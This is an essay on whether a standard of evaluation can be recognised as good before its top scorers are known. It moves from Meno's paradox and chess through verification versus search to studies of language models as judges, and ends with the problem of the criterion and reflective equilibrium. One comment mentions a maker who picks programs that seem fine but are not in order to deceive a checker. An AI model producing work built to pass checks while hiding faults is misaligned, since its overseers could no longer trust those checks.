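# Can a standard of evaluation be recognised as good before one knows what scores well under it?

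## What would it mean to know a standard before knowing what meets it?

A standard of evaluation is any rule, measure or trained sensibility that ranks or scores objects, such as those used by dog show judges or by teachers marking essays. People often search by scoring candidates against a standard and keeping those that score well. But they also have to choose the standard, and a bad one will consistently pick out bad objects. The natural test of a standard is whether the objects it ranks highly are good. Only someone who can already recognise good objects seems able to apply that test, and such a person seems to have little use for the standard. The puzzle is at least as old as Plato, and versions of it appear in epistemology, aesthetics, computer science and the theory of measurement.

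Artists who breed pictures by computer face this question in a simple form. McCormack (2020) describes their method, the interactive genetic algorithm. A program draws a set of pictures, typically 16 to 25, and the artist picks the most interesting ones. The program alters or combines these to make new pictures, and the artist picks again, until she is satisfied or gives up. A program could sort through far more pictures by itself, but it would need a formula for choosing, and artists took up the interactive method because they could not put their aesthetic judgement into computable form. Krol and McCormack (2026), in *Evolving to the Aesthetics of a Vision-Language Model*, still call the design of such formulas for abstract works an open problem. They try two substitutes, both built on models that handle pictures and text together. One gives each design an aesthetic score, and the other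 compares the candidates with each other.

Suppose an artist has both substitutes and they disagree. She has to decide which one will run the search overnight. Nobody has yet drawn the pictures she most wants, so she cannot check beforehand which substitute would rank them highly.

Her *base problem* is to find or make objects that are in fact good, and the standard is meant to help her solve it. What makes an object good varies from case to case. A bridge has to stand, while a picture may only have to still please the artist a year from now. The puzzle requires only that an object could score well but be bad, or score badly but be good, so we can state it without a general theory of what makes objects good.

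Standards come in several forms. A *fitness function* scores each candidate so that a search procedure can decide which to keep; the artist's overnight program needs one. An *aesthetic* is a standard held as taste, which someone can apply to a work but may be unable to state as a rule. A *reward function* scores the states, actions or outputs of an agent, such as a game-playing program, and designers train the agent to maximise that score.

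### Four things a person may know

Write S(x) for the score that a standard gives to an object x, and V(x) for how good x really is, judged by the base problem. "Knowing the standard" can then mean at least four things:

- knowing how to score, that is, having a procedure that gives S(x) for any x that someone puts forward;
- knowing some particular scores, such as S(a) and S(b);
- knowing the top scorer, the object for which S(x) is greatest;
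- knowing whether the standard is right, that is, whether S(x) follows V(x) closely enough for the purpose.

A person can know how to apply a standard without knowing what scores best under it. Anyone with a tape measure can find a person's height without knowing who is the tallest in the country. It is also possible to know a score without knowing the standard behind it, as a parent may know that a child got 71 in an examination but not how the examiners arrived at that mark. Even knowing both the standard and the scores is not enough to know whether the standard suits its purpose. Someone might know how to measure height and how tall everyone is, and still be wrong to choose a basketball team by height alone.

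The tape measure shows that one can know how to score without knowing the top scorer. The same is true in chess, where the missing knowledge matters far more. FIDE's *The Nature and Objectives of the Game of Chess* defines a win as attacking the opponent's king so that the opponent has no legal move. A beginner can check whether a final position is checkmate, but nobody knows whether best play by both sides from the starting position leads to a win for White, a draw or a win for Black.

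The opening position in chess must be a win for White, a win for Black or a draw. Shannon (1950), in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, took this from the theory of games, since chess has no element of chance after the choice of colours and each player sees every earlier move. He also described how one could find out which it is. One would list every possible continuation to its end, which must come because the fifty-move rule prevents endless games, and use the rules to determine each result. One would then work backwards, assigning to each earlier position the best result that the player to move can force. But the list is far too long. With about 30 legal moves in a typical position, one move by each side gives about 10³ possibilities, and a game of 40 moves gives about 10¹²⁰ variations. A machine that examined one variation every microsecond would need more than 10⁹⁰ years to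 choose its first move. Programmers have since carried out the backward calculation for endings with up to seven pieces, including kings, but the opening position has thirty-two.

So "knowing how to score" needs some care. For a finished game, chess players have a procedure that anyone can carry out. For the opening position they have one that anyone can state and nobody can carry out. What they know completely is what counts as winning, and centuries of ignorance about perfect play have not made that any less clear. (How much harder it is to find a good object than to check one is a separate matter.)

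In some games, knowing the standard makes it easy to find what meets it. In Nim, players take turns removing matches from one of several piles, and whoever takes the last match wins. Shannon gives the known test: write the number of matches in each pile in binary, one under another, and count the ones in each column. If every count is even, the player about to move loses against correct play; otherwise that player can win. Piles of 3, 4 and 5 are 011, 100 and 101, with counts of two, one and two, so the player to move can win by taking two matches from the pile of three. That leaves 001, 100 and 101, where every count is even. Someone who knows this test can find a best move by applying it to the result of each possible move. In a variant of chess that Shannon imagines, where a player may pass, a person can even know that White can get at least a draw without knowing which first move secures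 it. If White has a winning first move, White plays it. If not, White passes, and Black faces the same position in mirror image, so Black has no winning move either.

Since perfect play is out of reach, chess players use rougher standards. Shannon writes one down as a formula. It counts a queen as 9, a rook as 5, a bishop or a knight as 3, a pawn as 1, and a king as 200 so that its loss outweighs everything else. It takes off half a point for each pawn with one of three structural weaknesses and adds a tenth of a point for each legal move. The score is the player's total minus the opponent's. Any computer can apply this formula, but whether it is right remains open. Shannon does not claim much for it, since the half and the tenth are his own rough estimates. The principles behind the formula are generalisations from many games, and each principle probably has counterexamples.

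But chess players can test this formula by having a program play a few thousand games with it and a few thousand with another, then counting the wins. They don't need to know perfect play, or whether any position along the way was really won. The test works because checkmate is itself a standard, and nobody asks whether it is the right one, since the rules define winning that way. The artist with two ways of ranking pictures has nothing corresponding to checkmate, so the puzzle is a real difficulty for her.

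### Meno's paradox

The classical statement of the difficulty is in Plato's *Meno* (translated by W.R.M. Lamb in *Plato in Twelve Volumes, Vol. 2*, 1924), written in about 385 BCE according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato*. Meno has tried three times to say what virtue is, and Socrates has refuted him each time while claiming not to know the answer himself. Meno loses patience. How will Socrates look for something when he does not know what it is? Which of the things he does not know will he search for? And if he does find it, Meno asks, "how will you know it is the thing you did not know?" Socrates turns this into a dilemma in which nobody can inquire into what he knows, because he already knows it, or into what he does not know, because he does not know what to look for.

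The philosopher Gail Fine finds two objections in Meno's questions, according to a review of her book *The Possibility of Inquiry* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. The targeting objection is that an inquirer who does not know the thing she is looking for has nothing to aim at. The recognition objection is that she could not tell that she had found it. The recognition objection is the one that matters for standards. If Meno's questions are about a good standard instead of virtue, the objection is that someone who does not know what a good standard is could not tell that she had found one, which is the artist's problem with her two ways of ranking.

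Most readers answer Meno by denying that knowledge is all or nothing. Fine gives this answer in her interview with Marshall, in *All You Wanted to Know About Plato on Meno's Paradox*. Inquiry is impossible for someone who knows everything about a subject or has no idea of it at all, but most people are in between. They have partial knowledge, or true beliefs that fall short of knowledge, and these are enough to begin an inquiry and to recognise an answer.

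Plato illustrates the point with a geometry lesson. Socrates draws a square with two-foot sides, and so an area of four square feet, and asks a slave boy how long the sides of a square with twice the area would be. The boy confidently answers that the side must be doubled, but the square they draw has an area of sixteen square feet. He then tries three feet, which gives nine, and admits that he does not know. Socrates puts four of the original squares together and draws a diagonal across each, so that the diagonals enclose a tilted square. It contains four half-squares, where the original contained two. The boy works out that its area is eight square feet, and Socrates concludes that someone who does not know a thing may still have true opinions about it.

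This answers the dilemma, but it does so because Socrates fixed the target at the outset. The boy knows that the area must be eight, and he can work out the area of any square Socrates draws. He knows how to score a square and lacks only the one with the right score. He never has to ask whether eight square feet is the right area to want.

In the case of virtue, Meno and Socrates lack the standard itself. Shortly before the paradox, Meno agrees that nobody can know a part of virtue without knowing virtue itself. If so, neither of them could use a part such as justice as a known example to test a definition. Yet they had already been testing definitions against examples. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts, Meno's proposal that virtue is the ability to rule over others failed because children and slaves can have virtue too, and because unjust rule is not virtue. Fine defends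 this practice, telling Marshall that an inquirer may believe, but not know, that virtue is good and beneficial and that certain kinds of action or person are virtuous. These beliefs can guide the inquirer if they are true.

In Plato's *Meno*, the boy was sure that doubling a square's side would double its area, and a little arithmetic corrected him. If an inquirer has a false belief about which actions are virtuous, it is much less clear what would correct it, because the account of virtue that should do so is what she is still looking for. Some of her starting beliefs are also about which objects deserve high scores, which she was supposed to learn from the standard. Plato saw at least part of the problem. Later in the dialogue, his Socrates remarks that true opinions are useful while they last, but run away until someone ties them down with reasoning about causes.

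The reviewer for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews has a different doubt, that this answer is too easy to be the whole of Plato's. Meno already seems to have distinguished knowledge from correct belief, so the distinction would hardly have been new to him. Plato's answer also includes the theory of recollection, according to which the soul has lived many times and learned everything, so that finding a thing means remembering it. That would explain how anyone recognises the answer, but only by granting Meno's assumption that recognition needs earlier acquaintance. Of the other ancient philosophers Fine discusses, only Plutarch accepted the theory.

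### The circle, step by step

Applied to standards, the difficulty becomes an argument with nine steps.

1. A person wants good objects and does not yet know which objects are good.
2. She therefore needs a standard to search with, and has more than one to choose from.
3. A standard is good if it gives high scores to good objects and low scores to bad ones.
4. So she can find out whether a standard is good only by comparing its scores with what the objects deserve.
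5. To make that comparison she must know which objects deserve high scores.
6. She can know this only if she has already identified the good objects, or if she applies another standard that she knows to be good.
7. By step 1, she has not identified the good objects.
8. Any other standard needs the same test, which takes her back to step 4.
9. So a person who still needs a standard cannot tell a good one from a bad one.

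Chess players escape the circle at step 8, because the rules define checkmate and it needs no test. Plato's theory of recollection denies step 7 by claiming that the soul identified the good objects long ago and has forgotten them. Someone without a rulebook or knowledge from a previous life has to look for a weakness elsewhere in the argument. Philosophers call the general form of this circle, which concerns how anyone could come to know anything, the problem of the criterion.

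Step 4 does not clearly follow from step 3, because step 3 is about what makes a standard good and step 4 is about how a person finds that out. A coin is fair if heads and tails are equally likely, but a person can get evidence of that by examining its shape and balance, without tossing it. Perhaps people can also get evidence that a standard is good from how someone made it, or from who holds it, before anyone compares its scores with anything.

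Step 5 has a demanding reading and a modest one. Fine borrows a distinction from Lesley Brown, another scholar of ancient philosophy, between needing to know the thing one is inquiring into and needing to know something else as a stepping stone. On the demanding reading, a person must know the best object, or the merits of all the objects, before she can judge a standard. The chess formula is a counterexample, since players can test it without knowing the best way to play. On the modest reading, she needs only some roughly accurate beliefs about some objects. This is far more plausible, but step 7 does not rule out her having such beliefs. The artist does not know which of all possible pictures are good, but every round she picks out the best of the twenty in front of her.

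That ability lets her reject any formula that goes badly wrong on the pictures she has seen. But two formulas may agree with her about all of those pictures and still disagree with each other about the ones an overnight search would reach.

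## Does scoring an object require being able to produce a good one?

The artist who breeds pictures can pick the best of twenty designs even if she could not have drawn any of them. If only people who can make good objects could judge them, the circle would be very hard to escape. Computer scientists study a precise version of this question by comparing *verification*, checking whether a given object meets a standard, with *search*, finding one that does.

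Suppose someone has the numbers 3, 34, 4, 12, 5 and 2, and wants some of them to add up to 9. If a friend suggests 4 and 5, she can check the suggestion with one addition. Without a suggestion, she can try different selections until one works. Each number is either in or out, so there are 2⁶ = 64 possible selections. With sixty numbers there are 2⁶⁰, or about 10¹⁸, and trying them all would take about 36 years on a computer that tried a billion every second. Checking a suggestion would still take at most 59 additions.

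Some methods are faster than blind search. One is to split the sixty numbers into two groups of thirty, list the billion or so sums each group can make, and look for a pair of sums, one from each list, that add up to the target. This is feasible, but every two extra numbers double the length of both lists. If the numbers are all small, building a table of the totals they can reach is faster still. For long lists of large numbers, no known method avoids this kind of growth.

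Computer scientists sort such problems into classes. *P* contains the yes-or-no problems that some procedure can always answer quickly, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. *NP* contains the yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a proof that someone can check quickly. "Do any of these numbers add up to 9?" is in NP because 4 and 5 are themselves the proof. Everything in P is also in NP, since a checker who can solve a problem quickly can ignore the proof and work out the answer herself. Most computer scientists believe that some problems in NP are not in P, but nobody has proved this. If they are right, the subset-sum problem is one of these, because a fast method for it would give a fast method for everything in NP.

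If the conjecture is true, anyone can apply some standards quickly even though no quick method will always find something that meets them. Even if it is false, people can already check answers to subset-sum quickly but have not found a fast way to produce them.

### Answers that are hard to check

A quick way to check a "yes" does not always give a quick way to check a "no". Suppose the friend claims that no selection from the six numbers adds up to 13. A short argument shows that he is right. The number 34 is too large. If the selection includes 12, the rest must add up to 1, but the smallest number is 2. If it leaves out 12, the remaining 3, 4, 5 and 2 add up to 14, and dropping even the smallest of them gives 12. With sixty large numbers, there may be no such shortcut. Nobody knows a method that gives a short proof for every "no", and most computer scientists doubt that one exists.

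The same trouble affects claims that an object is the best, since they mean that nothing better exists. A driver can check that a delivery route is 480 kilometres long by adding up the distances, but to check that it is the shortest she has to rule out all the others. Some problems do have short proofs that a solution is the best. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, mention the "dual certificates" of convex optimisation, a field that includes many planning problems. For example, a baker has 4 kilograms of flour and 5 hours of oven time. A batch of biscuits takes 1 kilogram and 2 hours, and a batch of bread takes 2 kilograms and 1 hour. Two batches of biscuits and one of bread use everything up. She can show that no plan gives more than three batches by adding the kilograms to the hours. Each batch of either kind uses 3 units, and she has only 9.

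John Wentworth argues in *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* that the usual examples are misleading. They come from NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, so they show only that verification is easier than search when verification is easy. His counterexample is writing a computer program that eventually stops. This is trivial, since a program that prints "hello" and stops will do, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine for every program whether it stops.

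One commenter on Wentworth's post compares this to making a pile of sand more than six inches tall. Anyone can do it by making a twelve-inch pile, but checking whether a 6.0000001-inch pile qualifies would take a very precise instrument. The maker can choose an easy case, whereas the checker has to deal with whatever arrives. The commenter answers that a customer can send the borderline pile back and ask for a taller one, and can refuse any program that does not obviously stop. Another commenter points out that this is less reassuring if the maker is trying to deceive the customer, since he will look for programs that seem obviously fine but are not.

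Another commenter prefers the example of numbers that are the product of two primes. Anyone who multiplies the primes 101 and 103 knows that 10,403 is such a number. A person who receives only 10,403 has to look for the factors, and if the primes are hundreds of digits long, no known method will find them in a reasonable time on an ordinary computer. But if the person who multiplied the primes provides them too, the check is easy. How hard it is to score an object can therefore depend on what information comes with it.

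Software security has the same structure. Wentworth's critics in the discussion accept that showing an arbitrary program to be secure is much harder than writing a secure one. They add that someone who claims to have found a hole can prove it by breaking in. Claiming that a program has a hole is like suggesting 4 and 5, while claiming that it has none is like claiming that nothing adds up to 13.

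Jason Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, gives more everyday cases. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers takes about as long as adding them. Proposing a diet of bison and broccoli takes a moment, but finding out whether it is good for people takes years. Wei also observes that people can make checking easier by doing some work in advance, such as writing an answer key for a mathematics competition or a set of tests for a program. Anyone with the key can mark the final answers quickly, but only because somebody has already solved the problems. This kind of check doesn't help a person who doubts that anyone knows the answers.

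Being able to score an object doesn't guarantee being able to produce a good one, or vice versa. A person who can check any answer to a subset-sum problem may have no practical way to find one, and a person who can write programs that stop may be unable to tell whether someone else's program will stop.

### Choosing a refrigerator

In most of these cases, it is at least clear what counts as success. Wentworth thinks many practical problems are worse. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he attributes to the AI researcher Paul Christiano the view that solutions are generally easy to check, and disagrees with it. Wentworth expects that a close look at almost any object in his house would reveal faults he had never noticed and would gladly have paid to avoid. Since buyers do not notice such faults, manufacturers have little reason to fix them.

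His main example in the discussion below the post is buying a refrigerator. He wants the one that is best by his own long-term values, but he cannot write down a test that only the best refrigerator would pass. Even a perfect simulation of him would not help, because what he says he values and what he chooses both differ from what he values in the long run. A mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator was the best would not help either, because it would have to assume something about his values, and he does not understand them well enough to tell whether the assumption was correct. He concludes that the problem is not in NP.

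A commenter replies that this is true but has nothing to do with how much computing the problem needs. Complexity theory classifies problems that someone has already stated as computational tasks, and some of these are probably much harder to check than anything in NP. The commenter's example is counting the ways to make a logical formula true. Counting the selections that add up to 9 is similar. The selections 4 + 5 and 3 + 4 + 2 show that there are at least two, but showing that there are exactly two also means ruling out a third. With sixty numbers this could take a very long time, but the method still fits in one sentence: try every selection and count the ones that work.

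Nobody can describe such a procedure for the refrigerator, even a slow one. If the shopper had a formula that gave each refrigerator the right score, he could choose among forty refrigerators by applying it forty times. So he lacks the standard itself. The reply is convincing, and it limits how much the subset-sum example can help the artist, who already has two standards and needs to know which is right.

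Wentworth has another example that the reply does not cover. He is one of a hundred workers who each make one part of an expensive product, which works only if every part does. He makes a connector, and the product fails. Even if it is clear what the connector was supposed to do, he cannot tell whether he did his job properly, because finding out which parts failed would be a large project of its own. So a person with a good standard and ample computing power may still be unable to score an object because she lacks information about it.

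A further objection is that Wentworth doesn't address the familiar claim that checking is easier than making. He argues that checking is hard, which could be true even if making is much harder. A shopper who overlooks a refrigerator's faults could hardly have built a better one, and most people can tell that a chair is comfortable without being able to make one.

Wentworth accepts that some properties are easy to check, but says that these do not usually include everything that matters. He has often sat at a desk that seemed fine, noticed only later that his neck was sore, and then had to think to trace the pain to the position of the chair, desk and screen. The two sides are compatible, because shoppers can judge furniture far better than they can make it and still miss some of what makes it good when they check it in the shop. A standard made up of whatever is easy to check may therefore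 give a high score to a desk that hurts its owner.

### Comparing the two abilities in language models

Language models, which are programs that produce text, let researchers measure both abilities in one system, since the same model can answer a question and grade someone else's answer. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, studied a kind of model for which the two abilities seem impossible to separate. A language model gives every possible reply to a question a probability. An *implicit reward model* turns these probabilities into scores with the formula

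S = β × ln(p / p₀)

where p is the probability of the reply after training, p₀ is its probability before training, and β is a fixed positive number. A reply scores well if training has made it more likely. So raising the score of a correct reply also makes the model more likely to produce it, and one might expect that the model could not become a good judge without becoming a good solver.

Razin and colleagues prove that a model can score replies correctly even if it is very unlikely to produce a correct one. They count a model as a verifier with margin δ if it scores every correct reply at least δ higher than every incorrect one. They then construct a model that meets this condition, although its chance of producing a correct reply is at most e^(δ/β) times what it was before training, where β is a constant that scales the score. This is possible because a reply's score depends on the ratio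 of its probability after training to its probability before, and a very small probability can grow many times over and still be very small. If the model had a one-in-a-trillion chance of answering correctly before training and the factor is 1,000, its chance afterwards is at most one in a billion.

They also tested this on Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network that visit every point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a route only requires following it, but if P and NP differ, no fast method will always find one. They trained Pythia-1B, a small language model, on examples that each contained a network, a correct route and an ordering of the points that was not a route. On new networks, the model scored the correct route above the incorrect ordering 99.3% of the time. When they had it produce routes, none were correct, even for the networks it had trained on.

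This shows that a model can learn to judge without learning to solve, but the conditions were favourable. The model had to choose between two orderings, so guessing would have been right half the time, and it had learned from labelled examples of exactly this task.

Zhou and colleagues tested models without such special training and found that judging depended much more on solving. They gave fourteen open-source models and GPT-4o 4,444 problems in mathematics, college-level knowledge and reasoning about short texts. Each model tried each problem 64 times. Its share of correct answers measured its solving ability, and the average share across all the models measured the problem's difficulty. Each model then judged a sample of answers from all fifteen, seeing the working but no answer key. A judge's score was the average of the share of correct answers it accepted and the share of wrong answers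 it rejected, so guessing would score 50%.

Overall, better solvers were better judges, but the pattern changed with difficulty:

- On problems of medium difficulty, which the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, judging improved steadily with solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9.
- On hard problems, which they solved 10% to 30% of the time, better solvers were hardly better judges. In mathematics, accuracy levelled off at about 65%, and on hard problems about texts the judges did worse than guessing.
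- On easy problems, which they solved 80% to 90% of the time, judging improved with solving ability at first. Once a judge could itself solve about 90% of them, small further gains in solving brought large gains in judging.

Part of the explanation is that the judges often worked out their own answer and compared it with the given one, instead of checking the given one directly. Their ability to judge was therefore limited by their ability to solve the problem. If their own answer was wrong, they would reject a correct one. Zhou and colleagues examined the judges' written reasoning and found a solving mistake in 39.1% of the cases where a judge had rejected a correct answer to a hard problem.

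How well a model judged answers also depended on which model had written them. Qwen2.5-72B, one of the larger models, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical answers from Llama-3.1-8B, a much weaker solver, but only 17% of those from Qwen3-32B. Weak models tended to contradict themselves or make other obvious mistakes, while strong models made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. A judge that does well on poor work may therefore do badly on better work, even if nobody is trying to deceive it.

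Krumdick and colleagues (2025) had found a similar dependence in *No Free Labels*. As Zhou and colleagues report, a model's performance as a judge changed significantly with whether it could answer the question itself. The judges agreed much better with human graders when they had a good reference answer written by a person. Like Wei's answer key, the reference answer helped because a person had already solved the problem.

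By contrast, *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) concludes that verifying a solution tends to be easier than producing it, and its results seem at first to support this. Pandit and colleagues collected 200 solutions to recent Olympiad problems by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4, then among the strongest models. Mathematical experts spent over 500 hours marking the 1,860 steps and accepted 58% of them, counting a step as wrong if it relied on an earlier mistake. Each model then judged its own solutions. For each solution, the paper compares the share of steps that were correct (the solve rate) with the share on which the model's verdict agreed with the experts' (the verification rate). The verification rate was higher on all but a few problems.

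But this comparison is very generous to the judge. Suppose a solution has ten steps and seven are correct, so the solve rate is 70%. A judge that approves every step without reading it will agree with the experts on seven of them, so its verification rate will also be 70%. A verification rate is evidence of skill only to the extent that it exceeds the solve rate.

When Pandit and colleagues tested 29 models, the weaker language models did behave almost like that, approving nearly every step and catching almost no mistakes. On a measure that gives 50% for guessing, GPT-5 scored 86.5% at judging steps and Llama-3.3-70B 54.3%. Models that were better at mathematics tended to be better judges, and Pandit and colleagues suggest that a model may need some solving ability before it can judge at all. So *Hard2Verify* agrees with Zhou and colleagues more than its comparison of the two rates suggests.

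Models can, however, learn to judge answers to questions of fact before they can produce them. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) invented 150 facts, for example that Hoibalbali cures Blue Striped Axzazari disease, and trained eight models on sentences stating them. At intervals they had the models answer questions like "What is the cure for Blue Striped Axzazari disease?" and also judge whether a proposed answer was right. The models consistently learned to judge first, and at one stage they judged well above chance but could produce almost none of the answers. When training moved on to other facts, they also kept the ability to judge longer than the ability to answer.

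Davidson and colleagues found a similar gap for real facts. When they asked GPT 5.4 for the scores of basketball games from 2013, it gave the right score half the time. When they proposed a score instead, it accepted the right one 80% of the time and rejected a wrong one 88% of the time. These percentages exaggerate the difference, because a guess is far more likely to be right on a yes-or-no question than on a basketball score. The invented facts are better evidence, because the models judged them above chance even though they could recall hardly any.

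When Davidson and colleagues replaced one of the invented facts with a new version, the models began to give the new answer but accepted both it and the old answer as correct. They could produce the right answer and still misjudge a wrong one, much as a person can write a program that stops without being able to tell whether someone else's will.

These results conflict if each is meant to settle whether judging depends on solving. Razin and colleagues' model judged almost perfectly and solved nothing, whereas in the work of Zhou, Krumdick and Pandit and their colleagues, poor solvers were usually poor judges. The kind of task explains much of the difference. A route through a network contains everything a judge needs to check it. An Olympiad proof also sets out its steps, but seeing that one of them does not follow can take considerable mathematical skill. The answer to a factual question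 contains no evidence and there is nothing to work out, so the judge relies on memory, and psychologists have long distinguished recognising a name in a list from recalling it unaided.

Training may also explain some of the difference. Razin and colleagues trained their model on labelled examples of the task it would judge, whereas Zhou and colleagues gave general-purpose models only instructions. The general-purpose models might have judged better after similar training, though whether a judge trained on easy problems can be trusted with harder ones is another question. None of these experiments separated the two explanations, which would require giving the same models the same training on tasks with easily checked answers and on tasks without them.

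The artist's pictures belong to another category, which Davidson and colleagues call aesthetic. They observe that people can recognise the brilliance of Shakespeare's prose without being able to write like him, and that language models have rated stronger models' work above their own. But in all the experiments above, the researchers could check a judge against known correct answers, in the form of valid routes, answer keys, experts' marks or recorded scores. Nobody has correct answers for the artist's pictures, so the same method cannot test her judgement of them or either of her two formulas.

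## Which comes first, the standard or the cases?

If one of the artist's formulas gives a very low score to a picture she loves, either the formula is wrong or she is wrong about the picture. To decide which, she seems to need a formula she already trusts or a picture she already knows to be good. This is the problem of the criterion, which philosophers have mostly discussed in relation to beliefs.

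The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Problem of the Criterion* traces the problem to the *Outlines of Pyrrhonism* by Sextus Empiricus, an ancient Greek sceptic. The Stoics claimed to have a criterion of truth, which other philosophers disputed. Sextus argued that they could settle the dispute only with an agreed criterion, but could not agree on one until they had settled the dispute. He went beyond Meno's question about how anyone could recognise an unknown thing and asked how anyone could vouch for the means of recognising it.

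The American philosopher Roderick Chisholm revived the problem in the twentieth century. *The Problem of the Criterion* (Chisholm 1982) explains it with an image from Descartes. Anyone can remove the bad apples from a pile, because people know how good and bad apples look, feel and taste. Someone who wants to clear out her false beliefs also needs a way to tell them from the true ones, and there are good and bad ways of doing that. She may say that careful observation, logic and the theory of probability work well. But she can know this only if she can see that the beliefs she keeps by using them are true and the ones she rejects are false. A sceptic will then ask why she needed a method at all if she could already see which beliefs were true.

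Chisholm separates two questions, "What do we know?" and "How are we to decide whether we know?", and describes three responses:

- *Scepticism*: nobody can answer either question without first answering the other, so nobody can answer them at all.
- *Methodism*: a person starts with a criterion and uses it to work out what she knows.
- *Particularism*: a person starts with particular things she knows and uses them to work out a criterion.

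### Starting from a rule or from examples

John Locke, one of Chisholm's methodists, held that a belief is credible only if it has the right connection to sense experience. David Hume recommended burning books that failed a similar test. Chisholm objects that Locke's test is a sweeping generalisation and that Locke never explained how he arrived at it. He also objects that the test excludes far too much. People who applied it strictly could know that they were having certain sensations, but not that there are trees, houses or other people.

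This objection to the test will persuade only someone who already counts "there are trees" as knowledge, so it is itself particularist. Chisholm readily accepts being a particularist, like Thomas Reid and G. E. Moore. He imagines Moore raising a hand and saying that he knows it is a hand, and that this counts against any theory that implies otherwise.

Chisholm then shows how a criterion could be derived from such examples. People are usually right about what they see and hear, which suggests a rule he takes from St Augustine, that it is more reasonable to trust the senses than to distrust them. Hallucinations would be counterexamples to a rule without exceptions, so he limits it to occasions when a person has no reason for suspicion. If she remembers that somebody drugged her, for example, she should reconsider whether to trust her senses. Chisholm expects a full theory to need many more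 conditions, which he would find by adjusting the rule to fit cases he is sure about.

His reason for preferring particularism is brief: "there is the fact that we do know many things, after all". He admits that this begs the question, since a sceptic denies it, but he thinks every response to the problem does so. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, the sceptic also assumes without argument that neither question has an answer independent of the other.

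The philosopher Robert Amico complained that Chisholm had given no independent reason for choosing particularism. Chisholm replied that a particularist can at least produce a reasonable account of knowledge, while a methodist or a sceptic makes no progress. This is a good reason to work as a particularist, but not much of a reason to think that one's starting examples are correct.

Sankey, in *Relativism, Particularism and Reflective Equilibrium*, tries to strengthen the position by combining it with reliabilism. Reliabilists hold that a belief has the right kind of support if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs, even if the believer cannot prove that it does. Someone with good eyesight can know that there is a tree in front of her without having tested her eyes. In the same way, the artist may know that a picture is good if she is a good judge of pictures. But reliabilism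 doesn't help her find out whether she is a good judge.

She still has more reason to start from her choices than from either formula, because she has looked at hundreds of pictures and neither formula has a record of success. But she could fit a formula to her choices too closely. A formula with a separate clause for every picture she has liked would match all her choices but give her no way to judge the next picture. Epistemologists had similar trouble when they tried to fit a definition of knowledge to examples. According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2021), their definitions became more and more complex, and one worry about particularism is that a theory can sort every case correctly without giving any insight into what knowledge is.

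### Revising both

Nelson Goodman proposed in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955) that neither the standard nor the cases have to come first. He was asking what justifies the rules of logic. He answered that a rule is justified if it agrees with the inferences people accept, and an inference is justified if it agrees with the rules people accept. When they clash, people change whichever they are more willing to give up. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circle a virtuous one.

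When a rule conflicts with a particular inference, people sometimes revise the rule. Suppose someone believes that whatever is true of all members of a group is true of some of them. She then reads a sign that says "All trespassers will be prosecuted". If the sign scares everyone away, it may be true, but it won't be true that some trespassers will be prosecuted, because there won't be any. So she restricts her rule to groups that have members. In other cases people give up the inference. After a coin has landed heads five times, she may feel that tails is due, but she drops that inference when she sees that it conflicts with the rule that one toss doesn't affect the next.

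John Rawls applied the idea to ethics in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and gave the name *reflective equilibrium* to the state in which principles and judgements agree. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes his version. A person begins with her *considered judgements*, those she makes when she is well informed and calm and has nothing to gain from the answer. In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, she finds principles that fit these judgements and makes only small corrections. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, which Rawls preferred, she also considers rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from other fields, and she may change her mind about anything.

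Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, gives a small example, based on an article by the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson. A person has judgements about three cases:

- *The judge.* Rioters will kill five hostages unless a judge frames an innocent person and has her executed. He must not do it.
- *The switch.* A runaway trolley is about to kill five workmen. A bystander can divert it onto another track, where it will kill one. He may do it.
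- *The bridge.* A bystander can save the five workmen only by pushing a fat man off a bridge into the trolley's path. He must not do it.

She looks for a principle behind these judgements and tries "A person must let five die if saving them requires killing someone else". This fits her judgements about the judge and the bridge, but it forbids diverting the trolley.

1. She is confident about the switch, so she changes the principle to "Nobody may kill one person as a means of saving others". The execution would be the judge's means of calming the rioters, and the fat man's body would stop the trolley. But the workman's death is not a means to anything, because the trolley would miss the five even if the other track were empty. The new principle agrees with all three judgements.
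2. She tests it on a new case. The second track now loops back towards the five, so the trolley will reach them unless it hits the workman and stops. The principle forbids diverting it. Yet she can't believe that a few extra metres of track make the difference between right and wrong.
3. She considers an argument that Thomson published in 2008. The bystander would not throw himself under the trolley to save the five, and nobody thinks he has to. So how can he make the workman pay that price for him?
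4. The argument persuades her. She gives up her judgement about the switch and goes back to her original principle, which now agrees with everything she believes about these cases.

Thomson once thought that the bystander may divert the trolley, but in 2008 she concluded that he may not. The equilibrium is provisional, since another case or argument could upset it, and it is not the only one available. Someone who found the loop unimportant, or Thomson's argument unconvincing, could have stopped at the first step and kept all three judgements.

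*Pick Your Poison* (McCain and Rowley, 2014) mentions three philosophers who have used reflective equilibrium as a fourth response to the problem of the criterion. It differs from Chisholm's particularism because any judgement about a case can be revised. It also allows some progress without certainty, since the person in the example began with unproved beliefs and found that they could not all be true.

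### Can a prejudice be in equilibrium?

One worry is that beliefs can agree with each other and all be wrong. Imagine a man in 1900 who thinks that women should not vote, sit on juries or hold public office. His principle, that women should leave public affairs to men, agrees with all three judgements. He may also be calm, confident and convinced that he has nothing to gain.

Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath, who criticise the method of reflective equilibrium, argue that a person should start only from judgements that she is justified in holding. But she would then need a way to tell which judgements those are, which was the original problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defenders of the method mostly reject this restriction because they think that standards of justification should come out of the process, not precede it.

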